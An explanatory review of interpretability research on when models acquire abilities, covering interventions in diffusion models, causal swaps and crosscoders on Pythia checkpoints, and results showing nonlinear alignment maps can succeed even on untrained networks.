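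### Three ways to ask for a small blue circle

To test this, they took a model with a weak colour signal, in which red was about (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blue about (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). They asked its checkpoints for small blue circles in three ways:

- An ordinary prompt uses the same values for "blue" and "small" as in training.
- A linear intervention changes h, the vector that the model computes from the prompt and passes to the layers that generate the image. The new vector is h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large. Here h_blue is the part of h that points in the direction the model assigns to a very strong blue, and h_large is the equivalent for a large size. The researchers tried values of α up to 4 and of β up to 1.
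- An exaggerated prompt asks for a stronger blue than any in training, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).

They trained five models from different random starting points.

| Way of asking | Starts to work | Runs in which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 gradient steps | Some of the five |
| Linear intervention | About 6,000 steps | All five |
| Exaggerated prompt | About 6,000 steps | All five |

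The comparison slightly favours exaggerated prompts because the researchers tried five colour values, including the ordinary one, and reported the best result. If each value had a true success rate of 20% and they generated 32 images for each, the best of the five would average about 28%. This bias is too small to explain why the method worked consistently in every run.

The gap also appeared when training prompts were incomplete. In an experiment with coloured shapes, the researchers deleted the colour from half of the prompts for red triangles, then asked the model for blue triangles, which it had never seen. Exaggerated prompts reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

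In the experiment with photographs of celebrities, the training data left out women wearing hats. Ordinary prompts never produced this combination within 2 million training steps, but with the intervention, accuracy began to rise at around 500,000 steps. Because ordinary prompts never succeeded, this experiment does not show the ability preceding a later success with prompts.

*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) points out that experiments with a single object and continuous attributes cover the possible combinations much more densely than real data do. In its own experiments, models generalised less well as the training data omitted more combinations, especially of spatial relations. A gap of 2,000 steps for coloured circles is therefore weak evidence of how long such a gap would last in other settings.

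### Ability first, prompts later?

Park and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, the model learns to control colour and size separately, which gives it a "hidden capability" to combine them. In the second, it learns to use that capability in response to ordinary prompts. They hypothesise that generative models in general acquire abilities suddenly and consistently, but that ordinary prompts may not reveal them.

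Neither strengthening method worked before the path turned at 6,000 steps, which supports the idea of a transition. The researchers also tried classifier-free guidance, a common way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. At each denoising step, it exaggerates the difference between the noise the model predicts with the prompt and without it. Guidance also helped only after the turn, so a stronger signal wasn't enough at earlier checkpoints.

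To test the second phase, they replaced the component that turns prompts into h in earlier checkpoints with the one from the last checkpoint. If the image-generating layers could already produce the right images and only the link from prompts was missing, ordinary prompts should work from about 6,000 steps. This worked in some of the five runs but not in others. The main text reports that the swap succeeds in runs where the final model responds to ordinary prompts, while the appendix concludes only that the two components might develop separately in some runs.

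Where the transplant works, it is better evidence than the linear intervention because it uses an unscaled vector h from an ordinary prompt. But it also complicates the main text's account, in which the model has already separated the concepts at the turn. The appendix suggests that the image-generating layers learn early to use separate signals for colour and size, while the other component takes much longer to produce those signals from ordinary prompts. If so, the early model has only part of the ability, and the transplant supplies the rest.

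### How one gradual change could produce the gap

Explaining the gap might not require two phases. Park and colleagues fitted the turning paths with equations in which the model's target shifts from a small red circle to a small blue one at a chosen time, so the equations assume the transition they are meant to describe.

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derived similar paths from the training of simple linear networks that learn to copy a list of concept values. Let w be the strength with which a two-layer network's output follows the requested colour. If one ignores interactions between concepts, their equations reduce to

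dw/dt = 2a · w(1 − w)

where a is larger for a stronger concept signal or more varied data. From a small positive start, w stays near 0 for a while, then rises to 1 along an S-shaped curve.

Yang, Park and colleagues didn't test exaggerated prompts, but this equation suggests what would happen. If the training red is 0 and the training blue is 1, the strongest exaggerated prompt has a value of 2.75. The output is w times the prompt's value. Suppose the classifier labels any output above 0.5 as blue.

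| w | Output for ordinary prompt | Output for exaggerated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 (red) | 0.28 (red) |
| 0.2 | 0.20 (red) | 0.55 (blue) |
| 0.4 | 0.40 (red) | 1.10 (blue) |
| 0.6 | 0.60 (blue) | 1.65 (blue) |

Exaggerated prompts succeed once w passes 0.18, and ordinary prompts once it passes 0.5. If w starts at 0.001, it reaches the first threshold in about 78% of the time it takes to reach the second. In the experiment, the figure was about 75% (6,000 steps against 8,000). The starting value is invented, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows that a single, smoothly growing strength can produce a gap of this size.

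It can't explain why ordinary prompts failed in some runs while exaggerated ones worked in all of them, because w always reaches 1 in the end. Yang, Park and colleagues describe a failure in which interactions between concepts hold w near 0, but exaggerated prompts would then fail too. Something else must have differed between the runs, and a poor connection between prompts and the image-generating layers is a reasonable candidate.

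### Responding to a signal and using it

The linear intervention shows that, at 6,000 steps, the image-generating layers can draw a small blue circle when given a strong blue signal. No training image showed one, so this is a real ability. But the intervention doesn't show that these layers use the signal that way under an ordinary prompt, which may produce a signal too weak to have much effect.

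Copying part of an activation can produce the expected output by setting unusual values along a direction that ordinary inputs hardly activate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this and calls such a direction dormant.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of intervening on part of a network's state with the effect of copying in the whole state from another ordinary input, which contains only what the network computes. In language models, they found that directions trained to produce a large effect often changed the output more than copying the whole state did, and that most of this excess came from the training objective. Park and colleagues didn't train their directions this way, but they did scale them up.

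In the same comparison for the circles, copying the whole of h from an ordinary prompt for a small blue circle has the same effect as using that prompt, because the prompt affects the image only through h. At 6,000 steps, this still fails to produce a small blue circle, so the intervention's success depends on changing h beyond what the model computes from the prompt.

Could the intervention have supplied the missing computation? It picks out the blue part of h, strengthens it and weakens the part for "large", so it does some of the work of separating and balancing the concepts. It doesn't supply a picture of the answer, however. In this respect it is safer than the method in Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, which trains a steering vector on images of the target combination. That vector could carry information about the combination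 into the model. (Some methods are powerful enough to produce an effect in a network that has learned nothing.)

A control would take the colour part of h from an ordinary prompt for a large blue circle and put it, unscaled, into the run for a small red circle. If this produced small blue circles at 6,000 steps, the image-generating layers could already combine signals of ordinary strength, and the problem would be in how the model converts the unseen prompt into h. If it worked only after scaling, those layers would still respond too weakly to blue. Using random vectors of the same length would show whether the direction matters. The researchers should repeat these tests at checkpoints where the model already draws the three training combinations but its path hasn't turned, because a model that can't yet draw circles could fail for that reason alone.

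To test whether the model uses the signal, a researcher would instead give it an ordinary prompt for a small blue circle, remove the blue part of h and measure the colour score. If the score fell from, say, 0.3 to 0.1, the model would already be using the signal, even though both images count as red. Park and colleagues measured such scores for ordinary prompts, but not after removing the signal.

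### Competence depends on how researchers ask

Exaggerated prompts go in through the model's ordinary input, with values it never received in training, and don't change activations directly. If they count as a fair test, the model is competent at about 6,000 steps, but with only ordinary prompts it becomes competent at about 8,000 or, in some runs, not at all. Any claim about when the model became competent therefore has to specify the prompts used.

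Evaluators of language models face the same problem. Nordby (2025) notes in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* that failing to get an ability with one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks it. Nordby proposes soft prompts, which are input vectors that gradient descent adjusts until the model produces the desired behaviour. This searches far more widely than writing prompts by hand, but the training could put part of the answer into the prompt. A study of checkpoints should therefore use the same number of vectors and the same amount of prompt training for every checkpoint.

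### Language models at intermediate checkpoints

In language models, steering can also start to work after prompting does. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. Prompts could make the model express anger before steering had any noticeable effect. Steering towards anger began to work only after about 68% of training, and steering towards sadness, surprise or disgust worked later and less well.

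The model may have been able to respond to an anger signal earlier than this result suggests. She and colleagues computed a new steering direction at each checkpoint from the activations for angry and other scenarios. Before 48% of training, these directions looked like noise, so steering may have failed only because the method hadn't found the right direction. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand, lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue and had ChatGPT rate the anger in the replies, all of which could shift the onset. Park and colleagues had an easier task, because they could compute a direction for blue from a prompt that specified the colour.

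Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, come closer to testing use on ordinary inputs. Their prompts define endings for invented words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The examples cover three of the four combinations of size and number, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud. The model must then write the fourth, for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example writes "wug-or-um".

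At each checkpoint, the researchers stopped the answer position from attending either to the word "many" in the question or to the misleading "-um" in the example. They measured how much each block changed

m = log p(right answer) − log p(copied answer)

This removes access to information instead of adding a strong signal, so it shows what affects the model's answer to an ordinary prompt. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, the misleading ending had the larger effect at first. The requested value overtook it between 336 and 630 billion training tokens (roughly, words). Accuracy on a choice between four answers didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model wrote the right form without any choices only at about 3.6 trillion. So the model was using the request long before it was competent at the task, and competence took more than twice as much training when the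 prompt didn't list possible answers.

But copying doesn't seem to have been masking an existing ability to write the missing form. In a smaller model, Yang, Guo and colleagues trained ten attention heads (components that move information between positions) to stop attending to the misleading ending, and the model still never wrote the right form. This isn't conclusive, because the model may have had other ways to copy. When they instead added practice documents with definitions of endings and exercises in combining them, the model learned to write the form on most prompts. This worked even when the documents showed every combination used in the exercises, so the model needed practice in following definitions rather than in supplying missing combinations.

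The order of events also depends on how the model is trained. When the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on the task, the requested value began to control the model's output at about the same time as accuracy rose, or slightly later.

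## Grammar in Pythia: tracking causal effects across checkpoints

Park and colleagues strengthened a signal beyond anything their image generators computed from an ordinary prompt. In studies of grammar, researchers can take the replacement signal from a second ordinary sentence instead. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built 29 tasks for this purpose and ran them on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in one place and need different next words:

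- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

"Senators" is plural in both, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the first one wrong.

### Swapping along one direction

Suppose the model is processing the first sentence, called the base, and a researcher wants to change only the number of its subject. Let h_b be the activation at some layer and position in the base, h_s the activation at the same place in the second sentence, called the source, and a a direction of length 1. The swap replaces h_b with

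h_b′ = h_b + (h_s·a − h_b·a)a

The component along a now has the source's value, and everything perpendicular to a stays the same. If h_b = (2, 5), h_s = (−1, 4) and a = (1, 0), the result is (−1, 5).

Arora and colleagues measure the effect by the log odds-ratio

E = log [ p(is)/p(are) × p′(are)/p′(is) ]

where p is the model's probability for a word before the swap and p′ its probability afterwards. Say the model gives "is" 60% and "are" 10% before the swap, and 30% and 15% after it. Then E = log(6 × 0.5) = log 3, or about 1.10. The model still prefers "is", but the swap has cut the odds to a third of what they were. An effect of 0 means the odds did not change.

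### Reading directions and trained directions

The direction a can be the weight vector of a linear probe for the subject's number, scaled to length 1. The probe is not trained on the model's verb predictions.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, trains the direction on the model's output instead. It starts from a random a and keeps the model's weights fixed. It then adjusts a to minimise

−Σ log p′(y_s)

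where y_s is the word that fits the source sentence, here "are". This finds a direction along which swaps strongly change the output, whether or not the subject's number is easy to read along it.

The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the effect at the position where it was largest, then averaged over layers. The last column shows the result after subtracting the effect on a control task.

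| Direction | Effect, author/authors task | Effect, all 29 tasks | Selectivity, all 29 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained search (DAS) | 5.81 | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 4.78 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.86 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| None (copy the whole activation) | 4.91 | 4.23 | 4.29 |

On average, swapping along the trained direction has more than twice the effect of copying the whole activation, although the whole activation contains every difference between the two sentences at that position. The gap is small for the author/authors task and much larger for some others. In one of those tasks, the comma in "While the students dressed, the comedian" determines how the sentence continues. The effects there are 21.13 for DAS, 3.33 for the probe and 4.12 for the whole activation.

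A rough calculation suggests how one direction can outdo the whole activation. Let d = h_s − h_b, and suppose that adding a vector v to the base activation changes the log odds by w·v, for some fixed w. Copying the whole activation then has the effect w·d. A swap along a adds only (d·a)a, so its effect is (w·a)(d·a). This is largest when a points halfway between w and d:

best effect = ½(w·d + ‖w‖‖d‖)

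which is never smaller than w·d. Take d = (2, 0) and w = (1, 10). The sentences differ only in the first number, and copying the whole activation has an effect of 2. The best swap adds about (1.1, 1.0) and has an effect of 11. It gets most of this by changing the second number, which is the same in both sentences but strongly affects the output. DAS has to find one direction for hundreds of pairs, so it can't do this well on each of them, but its training rewards such directions.

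### Making the model say "dog"

To measure how much of the effect comes from the power of the search, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. They kept the sentences but replaced the two target words with "dog" and "give", so a swap from singular to plural should make the model predict "give". Nothing about plural subjects should lead the model to "give", so a method that produces this result must have built the connection itself. Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the arbitrary ones.

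DAS falls from 10.74 to 3.34 by this measure, so it could achieve roughly two thirds of its effect with arbitrary words. The formula above predicts a large loss. If the direction w that favours "give" over "dog" has nothing to do with number, w·d is close to 0 and copying the whole activation does almost nothing, but the best single direction still has an effect of ½‖w‖‖d‖. (Nonlinear versions of the search are more powerful still.)

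The probe's score rises from 3.66 to 4.24, which is only possible if swaps along its direction often moved the odds of "dog" and "give" the wrong way. One likely cause is that "give" is sometimes a natural continuation rather than an arbitrary one. In one task, "What the young man did was" should continue with "make", and "What the young man ate was" with "for". "Give" also fits the first sentence, but the control task assigns it to the second. The probe's effect on this task is 5.59 and its selectivity is 11.38. Leaving out this task and a longer version of it reduces the probe's lead over DAS from 0.90 to about 0.52.

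The control also puts DAS at a disadvantage by design. Changing the target words doesn't change which sentences are singular, so the probe's direction stays the same, whereas DAS can train a new direction for "dog" and "give". The control measures how much of the DAS effect training could have created, but not whether the model uses the probe's direction. The probe's single direction achieves 87% of the effect of copying the whole activation, without training on the output, which is better evidence for the probe.

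### Two constructions during training

Arora and colleagues then repeated the swaps at earlier checkpoints of Pythia-1B for two harder constructions.

The first involves negative polarity items, words such as "any" that usually need a negation or a question. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if "The" replaces "No", the next word should be "some". The finished model is correct 97% of the time.

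The second is the filler-gap dependency. In "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", "who" (the filler) stands for the person who helped, so nothing should follow "of" (the gap). With "that" instead of "who", the sentence needs another word there, such as "him". The finished model gets 89% of these right.

In both constructions, the word that differs comes long before the word the model has to predict. The model must carry the information from one position to the other, and swaps at each position show where that information is at each layer.

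| Training step | "No"/"The" and "any"/"some" | "who"/"that" and full stop/"him" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Effects at "No"/"The" in all layers but the last, and at the main verb, "landed" | |
| 2,000 | "Has" becomes important in the middle layers, and the effect at "No"/"The" retreats to the early layers | Effects at "who"/"that", at the following "the" and at the last word |
| 3,000 | "That" becomes another intermediate stop | |
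| After 10,000 | | The main verb, "forged", becomes another stop |

So the model first moves the information more or less directly to the position where it is used, and only later routes it through intermediate positions. In the fully trained model, information about the negation passes through "that" in the early layers and "has" in the middle layers before it reaches "landed". The model learns this route earlier than the filler-gap one and also ends up more accurate on negative polarity items, but two constructions are too few to show that earlier learning and higher accuracy are related.

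These steps can't serve as onsets without a baseline. DAS finds some effect at every checkpoint, even in the untrained network at step 0. This is expected from the formula, because d isn't zero even with random weights, so the search can find a direction that turns the difference between the sentences into a change in the output. The published checkpoint plots show raw effects without subtracting the control task. But DAS and the probe mostly agree on which positions matter at each layer, so the order in which positions join the route is more reliable than the size of the effects.

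### Stages or steady growth?

Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns both mechanisms in discrete stages. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) describes a steadier process in the same model. Kumon and Yanaka copied whole activations between sentences, a method that requires no trained direction. They did this at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000. For filler-gap dependencies, the effects increased from each checkpoint to the next, and faster in the early layers than in the later ones.

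The two accounts are compatible. The effect at "forged" may grow smoothly for thousands of steps but look like a new stage on a plot of a few checkpoints, once it is large enough to see. Steady growth over six checkpoints also doesn't rule out a jump between two of them. Deciding between stages and gradual growth would require testing many more of the checkpoints available for Pythia.

Kumon and Yanaka also found that timing depends on sentence type. For embedded questions such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", causal effects were close to their final level by step 4,000. For sentences such as "Who the dancer is listening to is you", they were still below their final level at step 10,000. The first type is about 15 times as common in a sample of English text. Although the finished model handles both types with largely the same attention heads, the effects developed at different times,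 so anyone saying when it learned "filler-gap dependencies" has to specify the construction.

### An effect at chance accuracy

Arora and colleagues give the model's accuracy alongside each checkpoint's effects, but they don't define an onset for either, so their study doesn't settle which came first. There is also a reason to expect the effect first. At the last layer and the last word, copying the whole activation makes the model produce exactly the output it would give for the source sentence. The effect there is

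E = log [p(is | author)/p(are | author)] + log [p(are | authors)/p(is | authors)]

which is the model's preference for the right verb in the first sentence plus its preference for the right verb in the second. Suppose a half-trained model always prefers "is", by 2 after "author" and by 1 after "authors". The effect is 2 − 1 = 1, so the subject's number already influences the verb. Accuracy is 50%, because the model gets every plural sentence wrong.

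After training, the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, has an accuracy of exactly 50% on the task with "What the young man did was" and "What the young man ate was". Yet copying the whole activation has an average effect of 2.43, and swapping along the probe's direction has an effect of 2.30. A general bias towards one word can keep accuracy at chance long after the model has started to use the feature. If researchers measured competence by the sum of the two preferences instead, this lead of causal effect over competence would disappear, because at the last layer the sum equals the effect of copying the whole activation.

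### Testing a trained direction on new sentences

A direction may also fit only the words it was trained on. When Kumon and Yanaka tested DAS on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, its results varied considerably, while copying whole activations gave consistent results.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses a stricter test, which learns a direction with DAS from some constructions and tests it on another. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) reports that, in a large Pythia model, directions from common constructions such as questions also worked on rarer ones, but directions from rarer constructions worked less well on common ones. A direction that works across constructions is less likely to be an artefact of one set of sentences. However, several constructions share some target words, so a direction that mainly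 promotes the full stop over "him" could also transfer.

Desai and Nair applied the same test to checkpoints of a small model trained on 100 million words of text similar to what is available to children. They report that the model may develop a shared mechanism even with so little data, although the mechanism depends on the particular words and the model needs far more text than a child does. Children show signs of understanding filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months.

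### Following the same feature across checkpoints

DAS and probes find a new direction at every checkpoint. If the direction at step 1,000 differs from the one at step 3,000, the model may have moved the same feature, or it may have replaced it with another. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, address this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. They run the same text through each checkpoint and combine the activations into one list of latents:

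f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_c

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, x̂_c is its reconstruction, f contains the activity of each latent, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent has one activity level for a given word, but a separate direction for each checkpoint. If a checkpoint lacks the feature, the latent's direction there should be close to zero in length.

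Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Pythia-1B. They chose checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000). Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rises from about 50% to above 90%.

To find out which latents matter for agreement, they start from

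m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

The indirect effect of a latent is the increase in m when its activity is set to zero, so a positive value means that the latent helps the model choose the right verb. They estimate this from gradients, since removing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow. The Relative Indirect Effect, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

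For example, latent 7489 responds to the singular noun "woman". Its RelIE at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens is [0.55, 0.10, 0.34], so a little over half of its total effect is at the first of these checkpoints, a tenth at the second and a third at the last. These invented effects would both produce that result:

| | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion | RelIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large effects | 1.66 | 0.31 | 1.03 | [0.55, 0.10, 0.34] |
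| Small effects | 0.166 | 0.031 | 0.103 | [0.55, 0.10, 0.34] |

Removing the latent at 1 billion tokens multiplies the odds of the wrong verb by about five in the first row, but raises them by less than a fifth in the second. RelIE also discards the sign of each effect, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks the same as one that helps equally at both. And a checkpoint's share can rise only because the effect at another checkpoint is smaller. RelIE is useful for comparing checkpoints, but it can't show whether an effect has passed a threshold.

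### From word endings to plural nouns

Many of the latents that matter at 1 billion tokens respond to particular words or word endings, such as "man", "-ans" in "vans" and "-ists" in "elitists". Broader latents appear at 4 billion, including one for plural nouns that refer to people, with a RelIE of [0.02, 0.68, 0.30]. A latent for prepositions, at [0.00, 0.01, 0.99], matters almost only at the last checkpoint. The last two checkpoints have similar accuracy and share most of their most influential latents, but each also has many of its own. The model therefore keeps changing how it handles agreement after its accuracy levels off.

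Bayazit and colleagues checked their gradient estimates by removing the ten most important latents for each type of agreement, one at a time, at pairs of checkpoints. If RelIE is accurate, latents with a larger share at the later checkpoint should also do more damage there when removed. The rank correlation between share and damage averaged 0.945 in Pythia-1B, against 0.787 for an older measure that compares only the lengths of a latent's directions. The length of a direction is a poor guide to its use early in training. The gap between the measures was widest from 128 million to 1 billion tokens, on sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The granddaughters of every customer", where the correlation was 0.934 for RelIE and 0.316 for the older measure.

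This check shows that the estimates agree with real removals, but it covers only latents selected for their large estimated effects. It also doesn't measure what the crosscoder misses. Replacing the middle layer's activations with their reconstructions raises the model's loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The increase is smaller early in training partly because the early model predicts text poorly anyway, but the list of latents may also be missing some features of the finished model.

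The dates are also coarse because there are so few checkpoints. The effect of the preposition latent could have begun to grow at any time between steps 2,000 and 143,000, which is almost 99% of training. Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints partly by looking for jumps in accuracy, so the dates of the representations aren't independent of when the model became competent.

A latent may affect the model's choice of verb before the model is competent at agreement. In the crosscoder for the two earliest checkpoints, a latent for the irregular plural "people" has 47% of its effect at 128 million tokens, when accuracy on agreement is still near chance. The model may already have been shifting the odds towards plural verbs after "people" without yet preferring them. But RelIE doesn't measure how large this effect was or whether it favoured the right verb. The formula for f also adds up the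 activations from both checkpoints, so the later model helps to determine when the latent is active in the earlier one. The model at 128 million tokens may not have been able to identify "people" this reliably by itself. To test this, a researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on the early checkpoint alone, look for a latent that responds to "people", and measure the size and sign of its effect on the verb.

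## Indirect objects: interventions that succeed on untrained models

Arora and colleagues trained a direction to change Pythia's choice of words and found some effect even at step 0. With a more flexible search, an intervention can succeed almost perfectly on a network with random weights. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved why this is possible and demonstrated it on a common test for language models.

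### A task with one thing to remember

The model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to name the recipient, Juana, who is the indirect object. If A is the first name and B is the second, the names in the completed text follow the order ABBA. If the second sentence began "Juana gave it to", the answer would be Kristi and the order would be ABAB.

Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for this task. It checks whether the order is ABAB or ABBA, stores the result in one variable, and then answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. A network could also solve the task without storing the order, for example by outputting the name that occurs only once. Correct answers therefore don't show that it uses this algorithm.

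An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of its variables always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network. To find the corresponding change, researchers use an alignment map. This is an invertible function φ that converts an activation h into a list of new numbers, z = φ(h), of the same length. They reserve some of these numbers for the variable (half of them, in the Pythia experiments). A swap then has four steps:

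1. Run the network on a base sentence, such as the one about Juana and Kristi, and compute z.
2. Do the same for a source sentence with the other order, such as "Friends Ann and Tom found a key at the park. Ann gave it to".
3. Replace the reserved numbers for the base sentence with those for the source sentence.
4. Convert the result back into an activation with φ⁻¹ and let the later layers finish the run.

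The algorithm now has Juana and Kristi as its names and ABAB as its order, so it outputs "Kristi". The swap succeeds if the network also outputs "Kristi". Copying the source sentence's answer, "Tom", would fail. Guessing between the two names would give an interchange-intervention accuracy (the share of successful swaps) of 50%.

The researchers train φ in the same way as Arora and colleagues' directions, to make the algorithm's answer more likely after each swap. A linear map here is a rotation of the activation space, possibly with a reflection. For nonlinear maps, they used a reversible network, each layer of which splits its input into halves p and q and computes

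p′ = p + F(q)

q′ = q + G(p′)

where F and G are small networks. Subtracting G(p′) from q′ recovers q, and subtracting F(q) from p′ then recovers p. The map therefore stays invertible however complicated F and G are, and adding layers makes it more flexible.

### Why an unrestricted map always works

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

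- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a suitable map φ. Suppose all sentences are numbered, with the base sentence as 1 and the source sentence as 2. Because no two sentences share an activation, φ can map the activation for sentence 1 to (1, 1), the activation for sentence 2 to (2, 2), and so on. If the first number is reserved for the variable, the swap replaces the base sentence's first number with the source sentence's, which produces (2, 1).

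No single sentence produces (2, 1), so the researcher can choose which activation φ⁻¹ converts it into. The pair identifies both sentences, which determine the algorithm's answer, "Kristi", so the researcher chooses an activation that makes the network output "Kristi". The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Slightly different activations produce the same output, so every pair of sentences can have its own activation.

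This map is a lookup table containing the algorithm's answer for every possible swap. The network only has to give different sentences different activations and be able to produce each name. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about powerful probes also relies on different sentences having different activations.

The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but it uses this assumption only for runs without a swap. In those runs, φ⁻¹ returns the original activation and the network gives its own answer. After a swap, the answer depends on the activation φ⁻¹ returns. A network that can't do the task might therefore pass a test made up only of swaps, and Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that some do.

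### Random networks that pass

The first experiments used a multilayer perceptron with three fully connected layers of 16 units. It receives four vectors and outputs whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The algorithm stores these two comparisons as variables. In trained networks, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first two, but nonlinear maps were near-perfect in all three. With random weights, the most flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

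Some maps exist but are hard to find. For an algorithm that stores the whole first vector, all the maps stayed near 50%, although the theorem suggests that a perfect one exists. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 examples reached 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million examples, it didn't exceed 55% even on its training data, so it was probably too small to represent the required function.

For indirect objects, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, making the swaps in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in all four even with random weights. In the two smaller models, the maps were less accurate after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map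 to extract the information it needs.

### A different onset for each map

They also trained maps at checkpoints of Pythia-410M, which begins to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | Interchange-intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every checkpoint, including step 0 |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Similar, but with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
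| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy, and is near-perfect only at the end |

If we take onset to be the first checkpoint that reaches 90% accuracy, the 8-layer map puts it at step 0, about 3,000 steps before the model begins to learn the task. With the linear map, onset doesn't clearly come before learning. Both results come from interventions on the same checkpoints, so researchers who use interventions instead of probes still have to choose how powerful the map should be.

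The 4-layer map could be especially misleading because it already worked at step 0, before its accuracy dipped around step 1,000 and then rose again. A researcher whose first checkpoint was step 1,000 would see only the rise and might conclude that the model was acquiring the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues think that around step 1,000 the model may mostly predict common words whatever the context, which would leave the map little influence over the output.

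Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear map because its curve looks sensible, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally. Choosing a map because its success follows the model's performance would also be circular, since it would guarantee that the representation and the skill appear together. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

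The result of the intervention also depends on how well the map is trained. On the random 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 of the map's training, then dropped suddenly. Stopping at step 5,000 would have made the intervention look like a failure. In one of five further training runs of Pythia-410M, the researchers found no good map even though the model had learned the task, probably because the map had trained badly.

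### Restricting maps to linear functions

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a logic task that two algorithms can solve, much as ab + bc can also be computed as b(a + c). They trained each network to use one of the two, so they knew which algorithm it used. At the second layer, linear maps scored almost 100% for that algorithm and about 65 or 75% for the other, while nonlinear maps scored near 100% for both. However, the training had stored the variables in separate units, which made them easy to recover with a linear map, and other networks may store their variables in ways that make this harder.

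A linear map can also create a connection the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* explains how a swap along a single direction can do this. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is −1 for ABBA and 1 for ABAB, but it is "disconnected", meaning that later layers ignore it. The second is "dormant", meaning that it is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but it would push the answer towards B if it were positive.

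Swapping either number alone does nothing. But take a base activation of (−1, 0), a source activation of (1, 0) and the diagonal direction a = (1, 1)/√2. The swap gives

(−1, 0) + [(2, 0)·a]a = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The dormant number is now 1, so the answer moves towards B, as the algorithm predicts. A search that rewards changes in the output will tend to find this diagonal, as with Arora and colleagues' trained directions, even though the network never uses the order of the names in this way.

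Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention isn't wrong just because it changes a part of the activation that doesn't affect later layers. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Parasite Features*, the direction in which earlier layers write a feature need not be at right angles to the directions that have no effect on later layers. For example, a network might represent ABBA as (−1, −1) and ABAB as (1, 1), while later layers use only the second number. The feature's real direction is then the diagonal, even though the first number has no effect on later layers.

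The reply is right that overlap with an ignored direction doesn't show that an intervention is misleading. But researchers can distinguish the two examples by copying the whole activation. In the first, this gives (1, 0), which has no effect. In the second, it changes the answer, because ordinary sentences already change the number that later layers read.

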